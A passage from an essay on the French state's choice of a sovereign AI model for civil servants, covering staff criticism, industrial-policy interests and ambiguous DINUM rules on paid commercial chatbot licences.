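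But that argument holds only if the official tool is good enough. Carbon (2026) argues in *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* that the state has chosen an AI that serves its staff poorly. If staff agree, some will keep pasting documents into the chatbots they prefer, and the state will have a weaker model without having protected its data. A weaker model may also need more checking. One manager in the trial said the Assistant generally saved no time because managers had to validate everything.

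The government also has an industrial interest in the choice. In September it signed a pact with the French software industry to speed up the use of sovereign products, according to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. Steady public orders may help Mistral improve, but they also make it awkward for DINUM to publish a test in which Mistral does worse than a competitor.

France doesn't have to use one model for everything. DINUM's guide, which has no regulatory force, is less absolute than Numerama's headline that ChatGPT was forbidden to civil servants. One passage allows ministries to buy paid versions of ChatGPT or Claude for their staff, with precautions. A later one allows commercial tools only for information that could be public, and only where the ministry has explicitly approved them. DINUM should decide which rule applies to paid licences. It could then keep the Assistant for internal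 documents and let ministries use a frontier model for work such as checking open-source code for security holes, where the data is already public and a missed flaw could do serious harm.
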